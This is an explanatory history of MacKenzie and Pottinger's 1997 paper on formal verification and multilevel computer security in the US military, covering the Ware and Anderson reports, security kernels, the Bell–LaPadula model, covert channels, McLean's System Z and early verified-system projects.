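# Donald MacKenzie and Garrel Pottinger on formal verification, computer security and the US military

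## The 1997 paper and the military problem it starts from, 1967 to 1972

*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), by Donald MacKenzie and Garrel Pottinger, is a history of the US military's efforts to keep secrets on shared computers and of the part mathematical proof played in them. It was published in the *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing* and covers the period from 1967 to the mid-1990s. Much of it concerns formal verification, which means proving mathematically, usually with a machine's help, that a computer system or its design has a stated property. One such property is that no user can ever read a file above their clearance.

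MacKenzie held a chair in sociology at Edinburgh University and had written on the social history of statistics and of missile guidance. Pottinger was a logician trained in philosophy. From 1986 to 1991 he worked at Odyssey Research Associates, a company in Ithaca, New York, where he helped build two verification systems, one of them meant for security properties. MacKenzie and Pottinger drew on technical reports, on interviews with and letters from people who had run the programmes, and on Pottinger's unpublished 1994 typescript about the proof requirements in the Orange Book, the Defense Department's later standard for rating secure systems. The interviews provide accounts from people close to the decisions, but they also bias the history slightly toward those who won an argument in 1972 and were still available to describe it in 1993.

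MacKenzie and Pottinger call their account neither definitive, because too much remained classified, nor comprehensive. It covers encryption, European work and banks' security concerns only as background. MacKenzie later wrote a book on computing, risk and proof, *Mechanizing Proof* (2001).

MacKenzie and Pottinger argue that the need to protect classified data made security the leading early field for formal verification, above all in the United States. Around 1980, specialists broadly agreed on what the problem was, what kind of design would solve it, and that proof should show the design had worked. Ten years later, that agreement had broken down. Proofs covered designs but not the running programs, the market for proven systems was small, and networks had overtaken the large shared computers that the theory was meant for. By 1997, MacKenzie and Pottinger thought the lead in formal verification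 was passing to safety-critical systems.

### What testing leaves open

Nobody can test everything a large program might do. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, pointed out that a computer has so many internal states that some will never occur in the machine's lifetime, and that a large program has so many internal paths that an error may appear rarely, or only once. For example, a program with 60 independent two-way branches has 2^60 paths, or about 10^18. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take about 36,000 years.

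This may not matter much for ordinary reliability, because most people can live with a fault that turns up once in a billion runs. It matters more for security, because an attacker deliberately looks for the one path that fails and then uses it every time.

Bernardi et al. (2025) define formal methods as unambiguous reasoning techniques based on rigorous mathematical models, and formal verification as the use of these methods to validate software. For example, a routine might be meant to let a program read memory only between two bounds. A tester would give it addresses and check whether it refuses the bad ones. A prover would show that every path to the read instruction includes a comparison with both bounds, and that the read goes ahead only if the comparison succeeds. This proof covers every address, including those nobody would have thought to test. But it assumes that the hardware works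 as its manual describes and that nothing changes the bounds between the check and the read, and it establishes only the property the prover wrote down.

### Strangers on one machine

In the 1950s, keeping data on computers secret posed little difficulty. Batch computers ran one program after another; users handed in punched cards and came back later for the output. There was some risk that one job's results would still be on a tape or disk while the next job ran, but staff could clear or lock away sensitive material between jobs fairly cheaply.

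Time-sharing let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals, with their programs and data in memory together. By 1963 a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 24 users. Programmers could now correct a program as it ran instead of waiting hours to learn that it had failed. They also shared main memory with people whom neither they nor the operators could see. Universities had to stop one program from overwriting another, but few people there minded much who read what. MacKenzie used Edinburgh's time-sharing system, which into the late 1980s admitted anyone who had a user's four-letter password.

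The armed services had paid for much of the early work on time-sharing, and they could not be so relaxed about security. They wanted to keep data of several classifications on one system, even though some of its users were not cleared for all of it. This came to be called multilevel security.

The problem became public in April 1967 at the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City, in a session chaired by Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. Bernard Peters spoke openly for the National Security Agency (NSA), whose initials people in the industry then joked stood for "No Such Agency". According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Peters told designers to presume that every program is hostile. Some machines already on sale stopped a program from writing outside its own area of memory, which is enough to contain accidents. But they did not stop it from reading there, and protecting classified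 material requires preventing illegal reads.

Peters relied on the monitor, as people then called the operating system, to protect the whole machine, and he wanted a responsible authority to approve it. He said designers should keep the critical code small so that it could be approved. He was especially concerned with the code that receives interrupts, the signals that pass control from a user's program to the monitor. Because this code could briefly access all of memory, someone had to certify that it was free of error for every input and every timing. He expected confidence to come from a few well-tested units rather than from proof. He thought a properly designed monitor would probably cost at most 10 percent more than a minimally acceptable one.

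Ware asked who could give such a certificate outside the military. A defence installation at least has a security officer who answers for the system, though the officer must take a computer expert's word for much of it. A businessman would have to trust the manufacturer, who might have left private entrances in the software. The designers of Multics, MIT's new time-sharing system, were no more confident. *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (1967), from the same conference, refers to protecting information in systems "still not fully comprehended".

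### No read up

A large contractor had meanwhile proposed to sell commercial customers time on an IBM mainframe that it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Defense Department found, to its embarrassment, that it had no policy on the matter. By October 1967 a task force under Ware was at work, with members from the NSA, the CIA, universities and contractors. Its findings, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), are usually called the Ware report.

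The task force applied the rules for paper documents to computers. Every user, terminal, file and job would have a "security flag" that combined a level (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) with any special categories and need-to-know limits. A user may read a file only if the user's flag is equal to or higher than the file's. This rule is called "no read up" because someone cleared for secret, for example, can read secret, confidential and unclassified files but not top-secret ones. Because of the categories, the flags cannot all be ranked in a single order. A top-secret clearance alone does not give access to a secret file on nuclear weapons, which requires a separate clearance.

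The rule is simple, but the task force found it awkward to apply to a running computer. A calculation can produce a result, such as the range of a bomber, that is more sensitive than any of its inputs, so the system cannot always work out the right flag for a new file by itself. The system should also not reveal that a forbidden file exists, so it responds to a request for one with "File not found". But a user may then innocently choose the same name for a new file, and the system has to reject the name without giving the reason.

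The Defense Science Board task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user is cleared and every terminal and line is protected, but not an open one that also served uncleared users over ordinary lines. It thought a complete proof of protection was beyond the state of the art, and advised designers to estimate the probability of a failure that would disclose secrets, so that an official could decide whether to accept the risk. This advice was not much help, since the task force said in the same document that such probabilities were very hard to estimate. It also lacked the data to put a figure on the cost of security, which makes Peters's 10 percent look like a guess.

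MacKenzie and Pottinger write that the proposals seem to have produced no immediate response. They cite Roger Schell, then a major in the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, who complained that Ware's panel had listed the problems and offered "almost nothing by way of solutions". But Ware (2000), announcing the online edition of *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, credited the document with launching computer security within the Defense Department. Earlier, in *Security and Privacy in the 80s*, Ware (1980) had called progress after 1967 very slow into the 1970s, except at a few defence installations. These accounts are compatible if the document's influence was real but came late.

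### The price of keeping secrets apart

In February 1972 Schell commissioned his own study, the results of which appear in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson 1972). James P. Anderson, a consultant, held the contract, and E. L. Glaser of Case Western Reserve University chaired the panel. Glaser had also chaired the technical panel of Ware's task force, and Anderson and the NSA's Daniel Edwards had sat on it. The new panel wrote that the earlier report might even have done harm by giving criteria that were necessary but not sufficient, so some of its members were criticising their own work.

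The new panel based its argument on the threat of a malicious user, someone authorized to use the system who writes programs to subvert it. Air Force sites avoided this threat by buying separate computers for separate jobs, running classified work at night with the terminals disconnected, or clearing every user for the most highly classified data on the machine. The panel estimated that these measures wasted about $100 million a year.

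That number is a rough estimate. The Anderson panel started with a yearly cost of $347 million for staff, equipment and physical security, and judged that the workarounds raised the cost of an average system by about 40 percent, within a range from 10 to over 100 percent. If $347 million is 1.4 times what secure systems would have cost, the excess is 347 − 347/1.4, or about $99 million. If the increase were 10 percent, the excess would be about $32 million.

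The evidence that existing systems were insecure was much harder. Tiger teams, groups hired to break into a system in order to test its security, had not failed in any attempt the panel knew of. After one successful break-in, the owner and the manufacturer of a large system had made more than 250 changes to its operating system, at a cost of 10 to 15 man-years. A second team got in with less than a week's work. The panel set out what it thought each remedy would cost the Air Force, and what it would then cost an enemy to get in:

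| State of the system | Cost to obtain | Cost to penetrate |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts of the operating system rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigned from the start | $10 million | "blocked" |

Experience supported the first two rows, but the last was only a hope, since nobody had built such a system. The panel proposed a programme to build one, and MacKenzie and Pottinger put its cost at $8 million. That sum covers only the main line of work, the secure prototype, over six fiscal years. The panel's own figures total $29.55 million when secure terminals and encryption equipment, interim fixes and longer-range research are included.

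### The reference monitor and the kernel

Schell had supplied the plan's two central ideas. One, the reference monitor, is the requirement that every access by a program to data, a device or another program be checked against authorised permissions. One can picture the permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and the permitted actions, such as read or write, in each cell.

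According to the Anderson panel, any mechanism that does the checking must meet three conditions. It must be tamper-proof, or an attacker will switch it off. It must always be invoked, because any program that can bypass it becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying it.

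The panel applied the conditions to a Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or print anything, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended. The check was therefore not always invoked. The operating system could not itself serve as the checking mechanism because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The system also failed the condition on tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

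This led to the security kernel, the small core of an operating system that implements the reference monitor. Designers would put all the security checks in a primitive layer next to the hardware instead of scattering them through a finished system. The rest of the operating system would have to go through that layer for anything that affected security. If the kernel was correct, mistakes elsewhere might crash the machine but could not leak secrets. The Mitre Corporation, a research organisation that had grown out of an MIT laboratory, built a demonstration kernel for the Air Force on a PDP-11/45, a small computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation. The kernel had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions in all, less than a hundredth of the size of GCOS III. Its small size also made it easier to guard against an enemy agent on the development team planting a hidden entrance, because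 the few people who write a kernel are far easier to watch than the many who write a whole operating system.

An evaluator cannot work out what to check from the kernel's size alone. Schell had seen people spend millions of dollars trying to secure systems by informal means, without success. He concluded from the tiger teams' record that they could show a system was insecure but not that it was secure, since a team that failed to get in might not have been clever enough. Patching after each break-in would therefore never end. Schell wanted a mathematical model of security that would lift evaluation above "a mere game of wits with an attacker", as he put it in 1979. The evaluator would check that the kernel correctly implemented the model instead of trying to imagine every possible attack. If it did, no attack, including one not yet invented, could achieve what the model ruled out.

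The Anderson panel divided the job into two steps, first proving that the model is secure and then showing that the system as built corresponds to the model. It suggested program-proving techniques as one way to do the second. Clark Weissman, a member of the panel, had already worked on ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system for classified sites. His paper *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* described controls based on a set-theoretic model of access rights. Specialists continued to dispute how easily an attacker could defeat those controls.

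Schell's argument is good within its limits, some of which the panel stated. The reference monitor depends on the system correctly identifying each user, guards and locks protecting the equipment, the communication lines being safe and the hardware working. It also needs a model that captures what "secure" means, and no-read-up alone is not enough. From 1972 the Electronic Systems Division funded research to find such a model, and the one David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at Mitre became the standard.

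## The Bell–LaPadula model and the limits of what it proves

ADEPT-50 already had a mathematical rule for labelling files. The system tracked the highest classification a job had touched and gave that label to every file the job created. Weissman called this the job's high-water mark, after the ring left in a bathtub. A job that read a confidential file and then a secret one would label its output secret, even if the output was only a page count. MacKenzie and Pottinger call this the first practical attempt to apply a mathematical model of multilevel security. But the rule did not specify what a program could do to existing files, and Schell and the Electronic Systems Division wanted a tighter definition.

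In *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), Bell and LaPadula set out to define security for the whole machine. The Ware task force had advised designers to estimate the probability of a leak, but Bell and LaPadula rejected approximate answers and wanted a definition under which a system was either secure or not.

### Subjects, objects and levels

A subject in the model is a running program that acts for a user. An object is anything that holds information, such as a file. Every subject and object has a security level, which combines a classification with a set of categories, much as the Ware task force's flags did. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. For example, (top secret, {nuclear}) dominates (secret, {nuclear}) but not (secret, {cryptography}).

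Rushby (1986) restated the model in more familiar notation in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*. Read access lets a subject observe an object but not alter it, append access lets it alter but not observe, and write access lets it do both. A user has a fixed clearance and a current level, which the clearance must dominate. Someone cleared for top secret can thus log in at the unclassified level to write an ordinary letter.

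The state of the system is a list of who currently has which access to what, together with everyone's levels and a matrix M of permissions. A state is secure if every access on the list meets three conditions. Here s is a subject, o is an object and ≥ means "dominates":

- Simple security property (no read up): if s can observe o, then clearance(s) ≥ level(o).
- *-property, pronounced "star property" (no write down): if s can alter o, then level(o) ≥ current(s), and if s can observe o, then current(s) ≥ level(o).
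- Discretionary security property: if s has access to o in mode x, then x is in the cell M[s, o].

Together, the two halves of the *-property imply that if a subject can observe one object and alter another, then level(altered) ≥ current(s) ≥ level(observed), so information can move only to an equal or higher level. The first two conditions are mandatory because they follow from clearances and classifications and bind every user. The third is discretionary because users grant the permissions in the matrix, though they cannot use these permissions to waive the first two conditions.

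### Why no-read-up is not enough

The rules for paper documents did not need to ban "writing down", because the services trusted cleared people not to copy, say, a top-secret page into an unclassified letter. They could not extend that trust to every program those people might run. Daniel Edwards, the NSA's member of the Anderson panel, introduced the term "Trojan horse" for a program that does its stated job and also secretly violates security.

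In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) described a real attack on an Air Force installation that relied on special programs to keep classified and unclassified jobs apart. Schell's tiger team submitted an unclassified job, used it to break into the operating system, and altered the separation programs so that they kept a hidden copy of classified jobs. A later unclassified job collected the copy.

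Suppose an officer with a top-secret clearance, logged in at that level, runs a handy text formatter that an uncleared colleague has written. The formatter contains hidden instructions to copy the officer's top-secret file PLAN into NOTES, an unclassified file belonging to the colleague. The attack needs three accesses:

1. The formatter opens PLAN to read it. It runs on the officer's behalf, with the officer's clearance and permissions, so all three conditions hold.
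2. The formatter opens NOTES to append to it. No-read-up does not apply, because appending observes nothing. The matrix is no obstacle either, since the colleague owns NOTES and has given everyone permission to append.
3. The colleague opens NOTES to read it. An unclassified user is reading an unclassified file, which every condition allows.

If no-read-up and the matrix were the only rules, the colleague would now have the plan, even though nobody had opened a file above their clearance. The *-property stops the attack at the second step. It requires level(NOTES) ≥ current(formatter), but unclassified does not dominate top secret, so the kernel blocks the write. This check does not depend on what the formatter would write or whether it is a Trojan horse, so the kernel would also block a harmless program running at top secret from appending the word "done" to NOTES.

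Bell and LaPadula did not include the *-property in their first volume, of March 1973, which covered only reading and need-to-know. But near the end they warned that a subject with append access might add material more highly classified than the file's label. They introduced the *-property in the second volume.

### The Basic Security Theorem

Bell and LaPadula wanted designers to be able to check a system one step at a time. They called a system secure if every state it can reach is secure. According to their Basic Security Theorem, a system is secure if and only if it starts in a secure state and every step meets both of these requirements: it adds no access that would violate a security condition in the new state, and it withdraws any existing access that would violate one, for instance because a label has changed.

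In the formal statement, the steps must satisfy "the conditions of theorems A1, A2, and A3". These are three supporting theorems, one for each condition. Theorem A1 is unrelated to Class A1, the highest rating in the Orange Book.

The proof is by induction. The starting state is secure by assumption. Suppose the state after n steps is secure and the system takes one more step. Every access in the resulting state is either new or left over. New accesses meet the conditions because the step adds only accesses that do, and leftover accesses meet them because the step withdraws any that don't. So the state after n + 1 steps is secure, and therefore every reachable state is. Conversely, a step that failed either requirement would leave a forbidden access in place, and the new state would not be secure.

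In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), McLean pointed out that the published definition of a secure system put no condition on the starting state. A system could therefore start in an insecure state, move to a secure one and still qualify as secure, which contradicts the "only if" part of the theorem. Bell later called the error real but not devastating.

Schell made a strong claim based on theorems of this kind, calling the kernel's design "penetration-proof" provided that the kernel precisely followed the model. He was writing for an Air Force audience, in an article protesting against the end of the service's kernel programme.

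Bell and LaPadula were careful to limit their claim to what happens inside the computer, which they described as only part of a total system. They said that their theorem applied only if the system guaranteed that nothing could bypass the rules. They also noted that a designer could satisfy the theorem with rules that never gave anyone access to anything, or with rules that seemed correct but still led the system into undesirable states. MacKenzie and Pottinger point out that in their 1976 report, Bell and LaPadula followed their most optimistic statement of the theorem's importance with provisos about trusted subjects and covert channels.

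### Trusted subjects

When Mitre applied the model to its demonstration kernel, the *-property turned out to be too simple. For example, a print spooler, which queues users' files for the printers, must run at top secret because it has to read top-secret files. The *-property then forbids it to put anything into the secret, confidential or unclassified queues. The designers could either build a separate printing path for each level or exempt the spooler from the rule.

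The Bell–LaPadula model exempts "trusted subjects" from the *-property, its no-write-down rule. These are programs that the designers rely on not to leak information, and they must still obey the no-read-up rule. Programs that back up files or connect to a network need similar exemptions. The model doesn't guarantee that exempt programs keep information secure, so someone has to prove separately that they never mix security levels, even under attack. The trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the security rules to hold, therefore includes these programs as well as the kernel.

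Such a proof can fail for reasons outside the program. Rushby recounts an attack in which a trusted program is copying one secret file into another. Meanwhile, a second program raises the source file's label to top secret, as the rules permit, and writes top-secret material into it. The trusted program then copies that material into a file labelled secret. The trusted program works as its designers intended, but they assumed that labels would not change during the copying. A rule against relabelling a file while any program has it open would prevent this attack.

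### Covert channels

A covert channel passes information through a mechanism that the security model does not treat as a store of information. Butler Lampson of Xerox introduced the term in the open literature in 1973, though people working on defence systems already knew of the problem.

MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a file lock. Most systems stop one program from changing a file while another is reading it. Suppose a Trojan horse running at top secret and an uncleared program can both open the same unclassified file. The Trojan horse may read the file but cannot write to it. At agreed moments, it opens the file to send a 1 or leaves it alone to send a 0. The uncleared program tries to write each time, and takes a refusal as a 1 and a success as a 0. Both programs use only accesses that the model permits, and the secret passes through the lock, which nobody had labelled as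 an object.

This is a storage channel. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, for instance by keeping the processor busy until a certain moment. Other users add noise to such channels, but a patient attacker can correct for it.

The practical risk from a covert channel depends on how fast it runs. The Orange Book, formally *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, treats a channel above 100 bits a second as high. At that rate, a message of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each takes 80 seconds. It accepts channels below 1 bit a second in most settings, where the same message takes more than two hours. It also advises designers to make it possible to audit the use of channels faster than 1 bit in 10 seconds. These limits are sensible protection for a large database, but they do little to protect a short cryptographic key, since a 56-bit key takes less than a minute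 to send at 1 bit a second.

Designers could not simply remove the channels, because users of one machine must share its processor, disks and locks. Giving each user the appearance of a private copy closes some channels but slows the machine for everyone. The team that built a kernel for IBM's System/370 computers concluded that it could only reduce the channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

MacKenzie and Pottinger link this difficulty to a 1976 theorem by Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman, which they present as showing that the problem of confining a program is unsolvable in general. The theorem is about permissions, not locks or clocks. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman considered systems whose commands can add and delete rights in an access matrix and create new subjects and objects. They asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, could put a particular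 right into a cell that did not have it. They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every such system, because the matrix can imitate a general-purpose computer, which turns the question into whether that computer ever halts.

The undecidability result rules out only an algorithm that decides safety for every system, so one can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found restricted classes for which an algorithm exists, such as systems where each command makes only one elementary change. *The Bell-LaPadula Computer Security Model Represented as a Special Case* (Pittelli, 1987) expresses Bell and LaPadula's model within Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's. Someone who knows a system's rules can prove by induction that they preserve the three conditions, as the Basic Security Theorem requires.

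### System Z

The longest dispute about the model began with a complaint that the theorem was too easy to prove. In his 1985 note, McLean, of the Naval Research Laboratory, reversed the *-property so that programs could write down. Under this rule a program could copy secrets into an unclassified file or, in McLean's example, the *Washington Post*. He then proved a Basic Security Theorem for the reversed rule, using the same induction as the original proof. The proof works for practically any condition on states, so it cannot be evidence that Bell and LaPadula chose the right one. McLean granted that they had never offered it as such evidence. They had only wanted to show that security can be checked step by step, and others had turned the theorem into an argument for the model.

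McLean first circulated System Z in an electronic forum in June 1986 and published it in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987). MacKenzie and Pottinger cite McLean's 1985 note as the source, but the note does not contain the example. System Z starts in a secure state and has one kind of step. When a subject requests any type of access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest security level, enters the permission in the access matrix and grants the access.

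The resulting state meets all the model's conditions. All levels are now equal, so each dominates every other, and both no-read-up and no-write-down hold. The permission is in the matrix, so the discretionary condition holds too. System Z is therefore secure by the theorem, even though an uncleared user can read any file in it just by asking.

McLean concluded that no definition based only on secure states can be adequate, because it leaves out how the system gets from one state to the next. He proposed conditions on these steps, such as requiring that a step that grants a new access leave all levels and permissions unchanged. System Z fails this condition. McLean was not satisfied with his own version either, because it still let a system raise a user's clearance whenever that user had no files open. He suspected that no single concept of security existed, and that each application might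 need its own.

Some defenders replied that everyone understood the model to include "tranquility", a rule against changing levels. McLean answered that the 1976 report did not state this rule and that one of its example rules broke it. Bell, in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security* (1988), replied that tranquility was in the first volume. He distinguished a strong form, in which the levels of objects never change, from a weak form, in which they change only when an authorised subject explicitly asks. Either form would exclude System Z.

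The documents partly support both men. Bell and LaPadula assumed fixed levels in their first theorem of 1973. But a few pages later they proved a revised theorem for systems that can raise clearances and lower the classification of objects, and said that designers could allow this "without security compromise". A system that declassified every file at once would satisfy that revised theorem. By 1976, their example rule for relabelling forbade untrusted programs to downgrade a file. Rushby observed that this check was essential to any real security, although the model's definition of security did not require it.

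Bell's main reply was that a model can leave things out, just as nobody faults Newton's theory of gravitation for omitting nuclear forces. He and LaPadula had chosen three aspects of security and defined the word by them, and a designer who wanted more could add it. In Bell's view, McLean had shown only that two definitions differed, and had then used his own intuition to decide which was wrong.

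Bell also argued that a system might legitimately need such a step. He imagined a portable computer for forward observers, soldiers who work close to the enemy. If capture is imminent, the computer overwrites every file and then relabels them all unclassified. A modeller who found the relabelling rule in the design would ask the designer whether she meant it, and she would say yes. The example helps Bell less than it first appears to, because the relabelling is safe only because the machine has erased the files, and the model does not represent their contents. Nobody could use the model to distinguish the observer's computer from one that declassified its secrets without erasing them.

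MacKenzie and Pottinger do not judge the dispute, for lack of space. Bell and McLean agreed that a system with this downgrading step meets the definition, so their disagreement is about how the model should be used. Bell's defence is good if a designer uses the model to help find mistakes, but McLean's objection is decisive when an evaluator treats conformity to the model as evidence that a system is secure, unless some further rule controls the labels. McLean noted that the Orange Book encouraged evaluators to treat conformity this way, since it called the *-property sufficient to stop Trojan horses from compromising information.

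Engineers did add such a rule. *Multics Design Document MDD-002* stated that nobody could change a label without special privilege, except by deleting the object or returning it to the system, and described this as the model's own tranquility axiom. Even careful rules for changing levels could allow leaks. Rushby describes a channel that P. S. Tasker of Mitre discovered. A Trojan horse reads a secret file and encodes its contents by choosing which unclassified files to open for reading. It closes the secret file, lowers its own current level, checks which files it still has open and writes down the decoded message. Every step satisfies the model. Banning all changes of level would close this channel, but McLean thought that even a ban on relabelling files would be too confining to be practical.

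### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, at the research institute SRI, proposed a definition that does without lists of accesses. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group can see. To test this for an uncleared user, take any sequence of commands that the system might receive and note the outputs the user gets. Then delete every command from users at higher levels, run the system again from the same start and compare:

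output(u, all commands) = output(u, commands with the higher users' removed)

If the two sides are equal for every possible sequence, the user cannot learn anything from what the others did.

The file lock fails this test. The system rejects the uncleared program's attempt to write when the Trojan horse's commands are included, but allows it when they are deleted. Because the outputs differ, the system is insecure by definition, even if nobody has noticed that a lock can hold information. System Z also fails, because an uncleared user who opens a downgraded file sees what a cleared user wrote there. Analysts using the Bell–LaPadula model had to search for covert channels separately. A proof of noninterference must rule them out, although it covers timing channels only if the designer counts the time of each response as part of the output.

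Honeywell first used the definition on a real system in LOCK, a hardware-based reference monitor meant to fit into various host computers. But noninterference is harder to satisfy than the three Bell–LaPadula conditions. C. T. Sennett of Britain's Defence Research Agency, whom MacKenzie and Pottinger quote, wrote in 1995 that it had made the conflict between security and functionality worse. For example, if top-secret users fill a shared disk, an unclassified user who tries to save a file gets an error message that depends on what the top-secret users did. To satisfy the definition strictly, the designer must give each level its own fixed share of the disk and leave unused space idle.

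## From proving programs to proving designs, 1973 to 1985

Whichever definition of security a design team chose, it still had to show that its system met that definition. This takes two proofs. A design proof shows that a specification, a precise description of what each operation of the system does, satisfies the security model. A code proof shows that the program implements the specification.

Suppose the specification lets a program append to a file only if the file's level dominates the program's current level. A design proof shows that this rule, together with the rules for every other operation, preserves no-write-down. Now suppose the programmer compares the classifications but forgets to compare the categories. A program running at (secret, {nuclear}) can then append to a file at (secret, {cryptography}), which the model forbids. The design proof is still valid. Testing might catch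 the mistake, but only a code proof would be certain to.

Researchers in the early 1970s expected to do both, and program proof was already a busy field in universities.

### The first attempts

SRI began designing its Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. According to the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1979), the goals of the Defense Department contract were to design a highly secure operating system and to be able to prove that it was secure. The team included Peter Neumann, who had worked on Multics at Bell Labs, and Robert Boyer. Boyer and J Strother Moore had written the theorem prover (a program that constructs proofs) that SRI's early work relied on.

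PSOS controlled access with capabilities rather than a separate security kernel. The SRI team thought kernels inflexible because each one is specific to a particular security model. A capability is an unforgeable token that gives its holder certain rights to one object, such as the right to read a particular file. The team split the system into a hierarchy of modules and formally specified each one, following a method that Feiertag and Neumann (1979), in *The foundations of a provably secure operating system (PSOS)*, called the Hierarchical Development Methodology.

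The full specification ran to 400 pages. The team worked hard on proving that the specification satisfied a security model, essentially Bell and LaPadula's plus similar rules to protect the integrity of data. They did only some work on proving the code. In their 1980 report, Neumann and his colleagues suggested that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because they had designed it so that someone might one day prove both the design and the implementation.

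In his memoir of the period, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer credits the project with a design method, a specification language and verification tools. He also says it left open how to create the first capability and how to compute whether a given distribution of capabilities was secure. A site could therefore have had a proven mechanism without knowing whether its files were safe.

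A group at the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA) was building a kernel to run the Unix operating system securely on a PDP-11. They spent less effort on specifications and more on proving the lowest-level assembly code. They verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel and claimed that, with enough resources, they could verify all of it. That claim holds only if the rest was no harder than the part they had done, and they never finished. Lipner points out in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the UCLA systems were also not multilevel. Even a complete proof would therefore not have met the Air Force's need.

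The Defense Department meanwhile tried to buy a verified system. Autodin II was to be a multilevel network carrying the department's data in short packets. One team of bidders proposed adding encryption to a network like the Arpanet, the department's research network. The other team, led by Western Union, proposed a security kernel and formal verification, and won the contract in late 1976. But the department's request for proposals had not adequately defined "kernel" or the formal specification and verification it wanted, and the project ended up in court over the meaning of "formal specification".

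Autodin II eventually got its security certification, but by then it was two and a half years late, and officials worried about its cost and whether it could survive an attack. In 1982 the department cancelled it and revived the encryption-based alternative. The episode shows that specialists had not yet agreed on terms precise enough for a contract. It is only weak evidence against proof itself, since a badly drafted contract could have made the project fail anyway.

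MacKenzie and Pottinger blame the slow progress partly on immature tools and partly on the models, which needed exceptions for trusted subjects before anyone could apply them. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed changing what people tried to verify. He wanted designers to treat a secure system as a distributed one, whose security comes partly from physically separating its components and partly from trusted functions inside some of them.

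### Secrecy, openness and Admiral Inman

The Air Force had stopped paying by then. Schell's most ambitious plan, Project Guardian, was to rebuild Multics around a security kernel, with money from the Air Force, Honeywell and the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The funding collapsed in 1976, early in the design. Lipner writes that some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that Schell's superiors may also have doubted that one service should solve a problem the whole department shared.

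The NSA was the obvious agency to take over, but its traditions did not suit the work. It protected information mainly through communications security, or COMSEC, which meant codes and coding machines. NSA experts decided what equipment the government needed, told manufacturers exactly how to build it and classified the results. Secrecy made sense for codes, because knowing even the general design of a coding machine could help an enemy. Computer security, or COMPUSEC, was newer and had less standing inside the agency. It also depended on academics, who needed to publish.

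COMSEC specialists wanted codes that an enemy had only a minute chance of breaking, while COMPUSEC specialists wanted systems proven impenetrable, at least until they accepted that they could not remove every covert channel. George Jelen, an NSA officer, pointed out in 1985 that secrecy would add nothing to a system that someone had proven impenetrable. But nobody had such a system, and publishing the details of an unproven one might help an attacker find a flaw that a proof would have ruled out.

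The NSA did pay for research, but its grant holders could not name it as their sponsor, and its staff normally could not say where they worked when they attended technical meetings. This secrecy may explain why sources differ on who funded PSOS. Lipner says that the NSA did, but Neumann, Robinson and colleagues (1975) named an Army body, "USA ECOM", as their client on the cover of *A Provably Secure Operating System*.

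Stephen Walker wanted a more open approach. In 1974 he had moved from the NSA to ARPA, where he kept several kernel projects going after the Air Force withdrew, and in 1978 he went to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. There he headed the Computer Security Initiative, which changed the Defense Department's strategy. The department had previously paid contractors to build secure systems. Walker wanted computer manufacturers to build them as ordinary products, which a government centre would then evaluate.

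Walker first suggested an autonomous office inside the NSA, without success. Early in 1980 he began circulating a plan for a federal centre at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, partly funded by the Department of Commerce. In August he explained it to the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman. As Walker remembered it 13 years later, Inman listened quietly until he heard where the centre would go, then pounded his desk and shouted, "I will never let that happen." He then calmed down, offered to support Walker's earlier idea of a centre within the NSA, and agreed that it should not be run like COMSEC.

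Walker did not know that Inman had already worked out this compromise privately with Walker's boss, Assistant Secretary Gerald Dineen. Inman later told Jelen about it. The centre began work inside the NSA in 1981, separate from the COMSEC organisation, with Schell as deputy director. In 1985 it became the National Computer Security Center. That year, a reorganisation merged the NSA's COMSEC and COMPUSEC functions, and the centre gradually lost the independence Walker had won for it.

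Walker's strategy also affected how much proof the government could ask for. A contractor can bill the government for years of verification, but a manufacturer has to recover the cost from sales. The centre evaluated products free of charge, but it did not pay firms to develop them.

### How the proof requirement shrank

In October 1979 Grace Nibaldi of Mitre proposed seven levels for rating operating systems, numbered from 0 to 6. The top three differed mainly in how far down the proof had to go:

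- Level 4 required a proof that a detailed specification satisfied the security model.
- Level 5 extended the proof to the source code, the program as its authors wrote it.
- Level 6 added analysis of the object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an insecure one.

Nibaldi also wanted formal verification of the hardware mechanisms at level 6, but said this would be beyond the state of the art in the 1980s. Walker thought the availability of trusted systems depended most on progress in verification, and in 1980 he described verification as the Initiative's main area of technology development.

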